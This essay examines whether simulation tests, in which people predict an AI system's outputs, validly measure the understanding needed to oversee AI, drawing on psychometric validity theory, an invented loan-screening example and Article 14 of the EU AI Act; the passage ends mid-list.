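# Construct validity of human-subject evaluations of AI explanation methods

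## AI explanations and tests of whether people understand them

Explainable AI is a research field that aims to make the behavior of AI systems understandable to people. Most current AI systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so even their developers often cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. An explanation method produces an account of why, which may highlight parts of the input, point to similar past cases, or give reasons in prose. To test whether these explanations help, researchers often ask people to predict what the AI system will do and treat correct predictions as a sign of understanding.

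Understanding AI explanations matters a great deal to overseers, the people responsible for checking an AI system's outputs and correcting or stopping the system. Overseers include loan officers who review automated decisions and engineers who monitor software agents. The safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on such oversight, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute.

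In an invented example, a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications. The system treats income and existing debt reasonably well, but it has also learned from old records to reject anyone with an employment gap of more than six months. This rule turns away good customers, because people with such gaps repay as reliably as everyone else. Nobody at the bank knows about the rule. The system rejects one applicant, Ana, who earns a good salary and owes little, because she spent eight months out of work two years ago.

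### What an explanation looks like

An explanation of Ana's rejection could take several forms. The most common in research is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a weight for how far it pushed the output one way or the other. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates LIME, an early and influential method of this type, with a model that predicts a patient has the flu. LIME marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for that prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can then judge whether the prediction rests on sensible grounds.

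LIME explains an AI system's output without using the system's internal workings. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where *f* is the AI system, *L* is the error *g* makes in imitating *f*, *π* sets how much each copy counts, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. The weights in *g* are the explanation. They describe the system's behavior near this one input and may be wrong elsewhere.

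Ribeiro and his coauthors also showed how an explanation can expose a bad rule. Their text classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94 percent of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. For loans, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) showed feature attributions as a bar chart. Purple bars marked features that counted toward rejection, green bars marked features that counted toward approval, and longer bars meant larger contributions. If the method worked well, Ana's chart would have a long purple bar next to her employment gap.

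Example-based explanations require the reader to infer more. In one version of their loan screen, Cau and Spano showed the three most similar applications from the AI's training data, along with the AI's prediction for each, and highlighted the values that differed from the current application. Ana's loan officer might see three other applicants with decent salaries, little debt and a gap in employment, all rejected. The officer would still have to work out that the gap is what they have in common and that it led to the rejections.

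Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write explanations of their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, distinguish step-by-step reasoning that leads up to an answer from a justification written afterward. For Ana, a language model might write that her income is adequate but that an interruption in employment points to unstable earnings. That explanation is easy to read but may not describe what produced the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls such self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because a model's rationale can be coherent but misleading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more hopeful and proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. By that criterion, a prediction test checks the explanation as well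 as the person who reads it.

Some other methods produce if-then rules, and others produce counterfactual explanations, which list changes to the input that would have altered the output ("with no gap in employment, the system would have approved this loan"). Counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual simulation, a test described below in which participants see a changed input and must predict the output themselves instead of being told it.

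### How a simulation test runs

In forward simulation, a participant predicts an AI system's output for a given input. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people did this task. Participants saw jagged curves on a chart and predicted whether the AI would label each one Class A or Class B. Colored shading marked the stretch of the curve that supposedly influenced the AI's output most. For the first 20 curves, participants saw the AI's actual answer after each prediction, so they could look for a pattern. They then made predictions for 20 test curves, which still had shading, but received no feedback.

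The simulation score is the share of predictions that match the AI system's outputs. Someone who correctly predicts the output for 14 of the 20 test items scores .70. Random guessing would average .50 because half the curves belonged to each class.

The researchers used a fixed rule instead of a real AI (a peak at a certain place meant Class A, a valley meant Class B) and hid the peak or valley among random bumps of about the same size. They therefore knew exactly what a correct explanation should highlight. Participants could not rely on prior knowledge, as they could with loans or photographs, and still had to work out what to look for in the areas the shading marked.

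Older studies arranged things differently, and the differences affect what a score can mean. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that many explanations give away the answer. LIME, for instance, can display the probability that the system assigns to each output, and a participant who reads it has nothing left to predict. They therefore kept the explained cases apart from the test cases. Their participants, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, went through four phases:

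1. They studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs, but without explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Hase and Bansal attribute any gain between the two rounds of prediction to the explanations, although a second look at the same examples could account for some of it. They also chose the test inputs so that the model was right on half of them. Otherwise, participants could have scored well by ignoring the model and always giving the correct answer. Some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned when they had to use it. In the experiment with the curves, the explanation stayed on the screen throughout, so the two designs place quite different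 demands on memory, though both are called forward simulation.

In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and the system's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. One of Hase and Bansal's items was a film review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had classed as positive. The changed version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the model classed that as positive too. Among the answers from people who had LIME or a similar past review to go on, five of six were right, up from three of six before they saw the explanations. Six answers are far too few to support a conclusion, but the item illustrates the task and how odd the machine-made edits can be.

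Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed asking people what they would need to change in an input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal revised this task to ask for predictions instead, because these are easier to collect and score in large numbers. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, still used the earlier form, asking participants to change one attribute of a wine or a mushroom to flip the AI's classification. Across 340 participants, accuracy was lower on this task than on forward simulation. The researchers attribute the difference to the backward reasoning it requires. Some of the difference may come from the format, since random guessing gets half of two-way predictions right on average, while a random edit may succeed less often.

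Hong and Roth used a prediction test to evaluate written explanations. Their 28 participants read a yes-or-no question (such as "Do all birds fly?"), the answer a "robot" had given, and a follow-up question (such as "Do some birds fly?"). The robot was GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Participants were instructed to predict the robot's answer to the follow-up, regardless of what they themselves thought was true. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

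### Why researchers use simplified tasks

None of these participants was overseeing anything, because the researchers deliberately left oversight out to save effort. The usual justification comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the real job | The real task, or a close part of it | Loan officers review live applications with explanations |
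| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Online volunteers predict the system's decisions |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computation stands in for human judgment | A program counts the features in each explanation |

Forward and counterfactual simulation belong to the human-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim regarded tests on the real task as strong evidence because such tests directly check what the system is for. But specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, while lay people are cheaper and far more numerous. A simplified task also lets researchers control conditions, for example by holding the difficulty constant while they vary the time available. Doshi-Velez and Kim said the simplified task should "maintain the essence of the target application", but they listed the question of which features make up that essence among the field's open problems.

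Researchers readily adopted the simplified tasks. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 studies with human participants and described forward simulation as one of the most prominent tests of what people objectively understand. Finance was the most common setting for such tests. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), recent work replaces human participants with language models because studies with people are difficult to scale. The paper warns that the language models can bypass the explanations. Their scores may reveal something about an explanation method, but they are not direct evidence of what a human overseer has understood.

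### Predicting the loan system and overseeing it

Suppose the bank's researchers run a forward simulation test. Volunteers see 20 past applications, predict each decision and learn what the system decided. Then they predict 20 more without feedback. One volunteer notices that the system rejects every applicant with a long gap in employment, applies that rule, and scores 1.00. When Ana's application comes up, he predicts that the system will reject her, and the researchers mark him correct. They are right to do so, because the task in forward simulation is to predict the system's output, whether or not that output is right.

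Ana's loan officer has nothing to predict, because the rejection is already on her screen. Nobody has told her that there is a fault to find, so she must ask for herself whether the decision is sound, notice that the gap caused the rejection, and know or find out that the gap is a poor reason to refuse a loan. Then she has to reverse the decision, look for other applicants whom the same rule has turned away, and get the system corrected or stopped.

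The volunteer has learned that the gap matters to the system, which the officer needs to know. But he may still consider the rule prudent banking and let every one of those rejections stand. An experienced officer who knows which applicants repay might overturn Ana's rejection at a glance but be unable to predict what the system will do with the next application.

Cau and Spano's study shows how much a score for correct decisions can differ from a score for predicting the AI. Its 288 participants decided for themselves whether to grant eight loans, in most conditions while seeing the AI's prediction, and the researchers compared each decision with the recorded correct outcome. The AI was wrong on three of the eight loans, so a participant who matched it every time would have scored 62.5 percent. The same answers would have scored 100 percent on a simulation test, which measures how well people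 predict the AI's output.

Researchers who use prediction tests acknowledge that people who can predict an AI's behavior may not work well with it. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) recommended prediction as a quick look at a person's mental model, meaning the person's own picture of how the system works. They assumed that good explanations lead to good mental models, and good mental models to good performance with the AI, but they called this a hypothesis "not to be taken for granted". Baer and colleagues likewise treat prediction as one ability among several and accept that it may not carry over to joint work with an AI. They defend it as a minimal requirement, because explanations that don't help people predict the AI under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is a reasonable argument for taking low scores seriously,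 but a much weaker one for treating high scores as evidence that explanations will improve decisions.

Understanding of an AI system is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from behavior. Researchers might infer from the volunteer's 20 predictions that he understands the loan system. Construct validity concerns whether theory and evidence support that inference. Concluding that he could also do the officer's job requires a further inference. Anyone choosing an explanation method or appointing an overseer therefore needs to know whether success at predicting an AI system shows that a person is ready to oversee it.

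## From a test score to a claim about oversight

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s. They had tests of anxiety and other traits but no direct measure of those traits to check the scores against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out what evidence could take the place of a direct check. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The correlation needs interpreting only when someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, since it might measure academic ambition instead. Students whose friends rate them as tense should also score higher if the test measures anxiety, while scores should rise with career goals if it measures ambition. The claim about anxiety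 gains support when a whole set of its predictions comes true and the predictions of rival claims fail.

Cronbach and Meehl called the expected relationships around a construct its nomological network. The network for understanding the bank's loan system might include the expectations that a person who understands the system can predict its decisions on applications unlike any she has studied, can identify the employment gap as the reason for Ana's rejection, and makes more mistakes if the researchers switch to another bank's system without telling her. Results that contradict the network are harder to interpret. If people with high simulation scores were no better than others at catching wrongful rejections, the test might not measure understanding, understanding might matter less to oversight than expected, or the experiment might have been flawed.

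Switching systems would be a useful check because forward simulation closely resembles an older test that turned out to be flawed. Many studies measured empathy by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. As Cronbach and Meehl recount, a mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge generally saw people, so a judge could do well without learning anything about the particular person. Similarly, a volunteer who assumes that every bank turns down people with large debts will predict many of the loan system's decisions without having learned anything about it.

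The empathy scores were accurate counts of successful predictions, but it was a mistake to read them as measures of empathy. This kind of mistake is the reason for Cronbach and Meehl's rule that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by three American professional associations, follow the same principle by defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores for a particular use. Shepard (2016) defends this definition in *Evaluating test validity*.

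### Two threats to an interpretation

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two main threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the construct. If none of the 20 applicants in the loan test had a gap in employment, a volunteer could score 1.00 and know nothing about the rule that rejected Ana.

The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something besides the construct produces consistent differences in scores. Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers the scores of people who have the attribute, as when a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned, which may be a difficulty of this kind because an overseer can often keep the explanation on the screen. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises the scores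 of people who lack the attribute. One of Messick's examples is a musician in a sight-reading exam who gets a piece he already knows well.

People can reasonably disagree about what is irrelevant to a test, and Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of broader mathematical competence. Similarly, whether memory is relevant to a test of oversight depends on what the overseer has to do. A loan officer who reads one explanation at a time hardly needs memory, but an officer who has to notice that the system has turned down thirty people with employment gaps since March does.

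Once researchers have settled what is irrelevant, they can sometimes estimate how much of the variance in test scores it accounts for. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a creativity test that correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, at least 16 percent (.40 squared) of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is irrelevant. Researchers could run the same calculation with a simulation test and a memory test.

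Messick regarded validity as a single overall judgment, but he distinguished six aspects of it so that researchers would not overlook any.

| Aspect | What the evidence should show | Question for the loan test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks are relevant to the construct and cover its important parts | Do the 20 applications include the cases where the system goes wrong? |
| Substantive | People use the mental processes that the theory describes | Do volunteers reason about the system, or guess what a bank would do? |
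| Structural | The scoring fits the way the construct is organized | Should 19 easy predictions make up for missing the gap rule? |
| Generalizability | The interpretation holds across tasks, groups, settings and times | Would the scores be similar with other applications next month? |
| External | Scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Do high scorers catch more wrongful rejections? |
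| Consequential | Use of the scores does no harm that stems from a flaw in the test | Does the bank appoint people who merely remember cases well? |

### From predictions to a decision

Researchers who work from a list of aspects may start with whatever is easiest. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, find that Messick's framework gives too little help in deciding which evidence matters most. They turn to Kane (2013), who treats validation as an argument in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. Researchers first write down the claims that lead from what people did on the test to the decision that someone will base on it, and then test those claims. Cook and Hatala advise giving priority to the most doubtful ones. They write for medical educators, who test doctors with simulated patients and virtual-reality equipment and usually care about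 the results only as a sign of how the doctors would treat real patients.

Suppose 100 volunteers study the loan system's decisions with similar past applications as explanations, and average .85 on a 20-item forward simulation test. Another 100 study the same decisions with bar charts of feature weights and average .70. The researchers conclude that the bank should show its officers similar applications. Kane typically divides such an argument into four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. *The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) borrows a pattern from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin to find the weak points. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, unless he has become an American citizen. Each inference from a test score has its own exceptions of this kind.

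Scoring turns a volunteer's answers into a number. For this to work, the researchers must have recorded the system's real outputs, and the volunteers must have understood that their task was to predict those outputs, not to say who deserved a loan. Researchers might learn from interviews that many volunteers had answered as if they were the loan officer. Or the system might give different decisions when given the same application twice, which would leave no single correct prediction. That is unlikely with a simple loan formula but common with language models. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI system's own randomness as a new source of measurement error.

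Generalization extends the result from the 20 predictions to all the predictions the researchers might have asked for, on other applications and other days. The relevant concept is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not error. In classical test theory, a person's score is *X* = *T* + *E*, where *T* is the true score (the person's average over endless repetitions of the test) and *E* is error. Reliability is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*.

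A short simulation test can easily have low reliability. Suppose the volunteers' true scores average .70 with a standard deviation of .10, so the variance of *T* is .01. On 20 right-or-wrong items, luck adds about another .01 of variance, so the reliability is .01/.02, or .50. A volunteer whose true score is .70 will often get .60 or .80. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a test *k* times as long, with items of the same kind, a reliability of *kρ*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the original test's reliability. With 80 items instead of 20, the reliability would rise from .50 to .80.

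Adding items to a test doesn't reduce the error caused by variation between days. Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, therefore estimates the error from each source separately, including the items, the occasion and the scorers. Peh and colleagues report that in tests of practical performance, a person's result depends heavily on which tasks they get. The generalization inference would fail for the loan test if volunteers who did well on one set of applications did no better than others on a second set, or if their advantage was gone a week later.

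High reliability does not guarantee that scores are interpreted correctly. Twenty nearly identical questions about employment gaps would give very consistent scores but cover only a small part of the system, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can lower validity. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) describes an example from an instrument that uses an AI model as the judge. Scores for tool execution, one of its nine dimensions, met the study's threshold for consistency, but the researchers concluded that the construct itself needed revision.

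At this point, specialists in language testing add an inference to Kane's usual four. Raymond and colleagues call it explanation, the claim that the intended construct accounts for the scores. They consider this consistent with Kane's approach, since he offered his four inferences "as examples and not as a checklist". The addition suits simulation tests because researchers often make this claim about them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues use simulation tasks to judge whether people have formed an accurate mental model of the AI's logic. *CoAX* (2026), which builds a computer model of how people reason with AI explanations, treats a match between a person's prediction and the AI's output as a sign of good understanding. To defend that interpretation, researchers have to show that people used their knowledge of the system to reach the matching answers. Modeling people's reasoning or asking them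 to think aloud could help. Evidence that they got the same scores another way would refute the interpretation.

Extrapolation, the inference from the test to the job, requires that whatever raised the volunteers' scores also helps loan officers, who know more about lending and have to find faults that nobody has pointed out. A bank could reject this inference if officers with high simulation scores let as many wrongful rejections stand as officers with low scores. *CoAX* relies on a weaker claim, that understanding the AI's predictions is a "necessary prerequisite" for working well with it. Evidence that officers regularly catch the system's mistakes without being able to predict its decisions would refute that claim.

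Deciding whether to adopt an explanation method takes more than good extrapolation. Cook and Hatala compare it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and to treatment that often doesn't help patients. Similar applications might help officers catch wrongful rejections but still be a bad choice if they took too long to read, or if they raised confidence far more than accuracy, as the explanations in Hong and Roth's study did. Adoption would also be unjustified if the bank could catch more errors at lower cost by having a second officer review a random sample of rejections.

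The later inferences tend to get less support than the earlier ones. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026) applies Kane's scheme to a test of how well people set up a surgical robot. A checklist of observable steps supports the scoring, and agreement between independent raters supports the generalization. Extrapolation has some support, partly because people took the test on a working robot. The decision inference is the least developed, and the researchers endorse the test for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accreditation. Forward simulation has weaker support for extrapolation because its volunteers never perform the officer's task.

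### Ranking people and ranking explanation methods

To choose an overseer by simulation score, the bank needs person-level validity, meaning that people with higher scores also do better at oversight. Choosing an explanation method by average score requires method-level validity, meaning that methods that raise simulation scores more also raise oversight performance more. Experiments like those of Hase and Bansal and of Baer and colleagues compare explanations, so their results apply to oversight only if method-level validity holds.

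A test can have either kind of validity without the other. In the invented numbers below, three officers at each of two banks take a simulation test and then review a batch of decisions that includes ten wrongful rejections. They do this twice, once with bar charts as explanations and once with similar applications. The batches are equally hard, and all the officers handle the sound decisions equally well.

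| Officer | Simulation score, bar charts | Errors caught, bar charts | Simulation score, similar applications | Errors caught, similar applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank: Bea | .60 | 3 | .75 | 3 |
| First bank: Carl | .70 | 5 | .85 | 5 |
| First bank: Dina | .80 | 7 | .95 | 7 |
| **First bank: average** | **.70** | **5** | **.85** | **5** |
| Second bank: Emil | .60 | 4 | .75 | 6 |
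| Second bank: Fay | .70 | 7 | .85 | 9 |
| Second bank: Gus | .80 | 4 | .95 | 6 |
| **Second bank: average** | **.70** | **5** | **.85** | **7** |

At the first bank, ranking the officers by simulation score gives the same order as ranking them by errors caught. Dina scores highest and catches the most errors with either explanation. But showing similar applications raises everyone's score by .15 and doesn't help anyone catch more errors, perhaps because the officers copy the decision in the most similar case. The bank could safely use the test to appoint Dina, but would waste money using it to choose an explanation.

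At the second bank, by contrast, the test correctly identifies the better explanation. Similar applications raise the average score by .15, and each officer catches two more errors. But the test is useless for choosing an officer, because Gus outscores Fay but catches three fewer errors. Individual scores there might depend mostly on memory for past cases, while the similar applications teach all three officers something about the gap rule. A test could also rank two methods correctly by luck, so evidence of method-level validity has to come from many methods, not just many people.

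Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' intellectual work in class along with their scores, but a poor one if coaching improves only their test-taking. An explanation method is a kind of coaching, and a gain in simulation scores doesn't show whether it improved the ability the test is meant to measure or only performance on the test.

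Person-level validity can also arise for reasons unrelated to understanding. Messick noted that if a job requires reading skill as well as subject knowledge, a test's reading demands help it predict job performance but make it a worse measure of knowledge. Similarly, patient, careful readers may do well both at predicting the loan system's decisions and at reviewing them. The bank could then use test scores to choose officers, but it couldn't tell from this correlation which explanation to give them.

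Low reliability is a bigger problem for comparing individual volunteers than for comparing group averages. A 20-item test with a reliability of .50 is a poor basis for choosing between two volunteers. The average of 100 volunteers is much steadier, with a standard error of about .014, so the difference between .70 and .85 is very unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. Reliability can be low even when an explanation is very effective. If the explanation taught everyone the same amount, the volunteers' true scores would hardly differ, and most of the remaining variation would be error. But adding volunteers does not make up for having few items. If everyone answers the same 20 questions, an explanation that happens to suit those questions will look good however many people take the test.

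Method-level claims are claims about cause and effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on language models in psychological research, explains that causal inference treats construct validity as one of several parallel types of validity, while psychometricians treat it as the overall case for an interpretation. An experimenter who has properly randomized volunteers to two explanations can therefore be right that one of them caused higher scores and still have no evidence that those scores reflect understanding.

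### Disputes over the concept of validity

Some theorists think this apparatus has grown too large. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want validation research to examine how the attribute affects the scores, not how it correlates with other things.

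Their definition would require researchers who use simulation tests to show that understanding of the loan system is a single attribute that people have more or less of, and that it produces their predictions. Understanding may instead be a loose collection of facts about debts, incomes and employment gaps, in which case a total score would combine several attributes without measuring any one of them. If the attribute does exist, researchers could test whether it produces the predictions by teaching the gap rule to half the volunteers and checking whether those volunteers improve only on applicants with gaps. A strong correlation between simulation scores and officers' performance might be useful to the bank, but it would not be enough to show that the test is valid under this definition.

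Shepard objects that scores have more than one cause. If both intelligence and practice on similar questions raise scores on an intelligence test, she argues, the test should be considered less valid, but the causal definition doesn't account for this. She also quotes Borsboom and his coauthors, who admit that calling a test valid in their sense does not imply that it is reliable, predicts accurately or is free from bias. A bank told only that a simulation test was valid in this sense would not know whether to rely on it.

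In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) keep the causal view but require a causal relationship "of sufficient strength", which leaves room for other influences. They also distinguish a test's validity potential from the realised validity of particular scores. A forward simulation test might be able to measure understanding but fail to do so in a particular study because the explanations gave away the answers. On this view, researchers have to collect evidence from their own participants rather than only cite an earlier study in which the test worked.

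In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the standard definition mixes two questions: what scores mean, and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Evidence that a biology exam covers the curriculum supports the claim that it measures knowledge of biology, but doesn't show that schools should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail. Likewise, a finding that the exam keeps more pupils in school would not show that it measures knowledge of biology. Cizek considers a sound interpretation of the scores necessary for any use of them, but never sufficient.

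If researchers followed Cizek, they would remove Kane's decision inference from validation. They would use psychometric evidence to support the claim that simulation scores reflect understanding. Before adopting an explanation method, the bank would use the methods of program evaluation, such as cost-effectiveness studies and consultation with the people affected. Readers would also more easily notice when a paper gives evidence about what scores mean but ends with advice about use.

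Shepard thinks the separation would mislead the public, who take a valid test to be one that is fit for its purpose. She cites *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used intelligence tests to select people for higher-level jobs. The tests put Black workers at a disadvantage, and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to job performance. The court held that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A simulation test for overseers would have to meet the same demand. The bank needs evidence about what the test scores mean and evidence about using them to choose an officer, whether or not it calls both validity. Neither Cizek nor Shepard would let it choose an officer based only on evidence about what the scores mean.

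### Validity in AI evaluation

AI researchers have recently begun to apply these ideas to their own tests, although mostly to tests that AI systems take. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, contrasts psychometricians, who define a construct and collect evidence that a test measures it, with designers of AI benchmarks, who mainly want to rank models by task performance and treat validity as secondary. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the older categories of validity to evaluations of AI agents. It recommends checking whether an evaluation covers the whole construct or only a part that is easy to measure, and whether scores correlate with an outside criterion and with related measures. Simulation tests may also cover only the part that is easy to measure, since convenience was one of the reasons given for using them.

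Peh and colleagues come closest to the problem of oversight, because they test people. Their subject is how well someone works with an AI assistant, and their main worry is the candidate who pastes the task into the assistant and submits whatever comes back. They treat this as an extreme form of construct-irrelevant easiness and adapt a standard formula for guessing on multiple-choice questions:

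*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*

*F* is the probability that the person can do the item through skill, *c* is the success rate of the fallback strategy that takes the least effort, and *P* is the probability of a correct answer. When the fallback is to submit the AI's own output, *c* is the item's AI floor. The floor reduces the information that the item gives about the person, multiplying it by 1 − *c*/*P*.

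The formula also applies to forward simulation, where the fallback may be a coin flip or a guess at what any sensible bank would do. Suppose a volunteer knows the system well enough to predict half its decisions, so that *F* is .50. If she flips a coin for the rest, her score *P* is .75, and each item gives a third of the information about her knowledge of the system that it would give if guessing never worked. If she instead relies on assumptions about banks that are right 80 percent of the time, her score rises to .90, but the share of information falls to a ninth.

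Peh and colleagues advise test designers to estimate the floor before they use an item, using the strongest low-effort strategy they can find. When they tested their own grading, one of 155 attempts at plain copying passed. They designed the test themselves, and they acknowledge that its validity argument still needs support. But researchers who study explanations could take the same precaution with little effort by calculating how often a few simple strategies match the AI's outputs before they recruit participants.

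Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is supposed to check. If a study found that simulation scores did not predict oversight performance, a poor measure of oversight could be the reason. Peh and colleagues cite a 2026 review of measures of competence in using generative AI, which found no validated test of the full set of skills a person needs to control AI agents, including recovering from errors and checking the agents' work.

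*Position* (2025), which treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social science measurement, distinguishes four levels. The first is the background concept, the broad and often disputed range of meanings that people attach to a word such as "understanding". The second is the systematized concept, a specific formulation that usually includes an explicit definition. The third is the measurement instruments, and the fourth is the measurements they produce. Researchers who go straight from the word "understanding" to a count of correct predictions skip the definition, so nobody can say which parts of the construct their test has left out. For the loan system, a definition would have to specify what an officer needs to know to recognize that Ana's rejection was wrong and to correct it.

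## The understanding that oversight needs

An officer reviewing Ana's rejection needs to know different things at different points in the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor an AI system, assess the risks, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor the results. Splitting this loop into smaller tasks shows what an overseer has to understand for each one and how much of that understanding a prediction test could detect.

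### Five tasks of an overseer

The officer's most frequent task is judging a single output. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong and act once the evidence is strong enough. She can err by letting a wrongful rejection stand or by overturning a sound one. If she overturned every rejection, she would catch all the wrongful ones but also reverse all the sound ones. To judge well, she needs a standard that doesn't come from the AI system, such as her own knowledge of who repays.

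Noticing a pattern of faults requires seeing many decisions, because each rejection on its own may not look bad enough to overturn. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which often uses data collected over days or weeks and may be a different person's job. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a faulty scan report while a clinical safety officer watches for trends. At the bank, an officer who sees one application in fifty may never notice that the system rejects everyone with a long employment gap, however well she understands the decisions she sees.

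Predicting where the system will fail is different from predicting its outputs. To foresee a wrong decision on a particular application, the officer has to predict the decision and also know that it will be wrong. Suppose the system errs on 10 of every 100 applications. Someone who knows the correct decision on each application, and assumes that the system always makes it, will correctly predict 90 of the 100 outputs and none of the failures. An officer who knows the gap rule can predict some of the failures. If a local factory closed last year, for example, she can expect the system to wrongly reject many of its former workers when they apply for loans.

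Choosing a correction requires knowing where the fault came from. The bank could overturn Ana's rejection, which would help only her. It could also send every applicant with an employment gap to a human reviewer, retrain the system without the gap as an input, or retrain it on better records. If the system also receives the dates of each applicant's recent jobs, removing the gap as an input may change little, because the system can infer it from the dates.

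To stop the system, the officer needs a working control and permission to use it, and must judge that continuing would do more harm than stopping. The officer also has to know what happens to applications once the system stops. They might wait in a queue or go to human reviewers, but a badly designed system might automatically reject them all.

### Article 14 and the conditions for effective oversight

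Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, offers a check on this list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
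- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Most of the five tasks have a counterpart in the article. Judging Ana's case involves interpreting the output and perhaps reversing it. Monitoring for anomalies should reveal patterns, and an officer who knows the system's limitations should be able to say where it will fail. The article covers corrections less fully, including reversing outputs and intervening in the system's operation but not finding the cause of a fault. It does not require overseers to be able to predict the system's ordinary outputs.

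Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examined a nearly final version of Article 14 and called these measures a "loose collection of items". The measures range from a concrete stop button to an understanding of the system's limitations, which could mean almost anything. Sterz and colleagues also noticed that the list omits the system's input, and the current text still does. If the bank's records wrongly gave Ana an eight-month gap, her officer could interpret the output perfectly and still miss the mistake. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, cite an analysis that found the Act's rules too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability. Article 14 can therefore help researchers spot what a test leaves out, but it doesn't specify what score would be good enough.

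The five tasks leave out automation bias because it concerns what the officer knows about herself, though it can spoil her work on all of them. Knowing about the bias may not protect her much. She could define it correctly in a written exam and still, late on a Friday afternoon, approve whatever the screen shows. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. One such cause could be a productivity target that rewards officers for accepting outputs quickly.

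Understanding is also only part of what makes an overseer effective. Sterz and colleagues name four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to change what happens;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation;
- self-control, which exhaustion can undermine;
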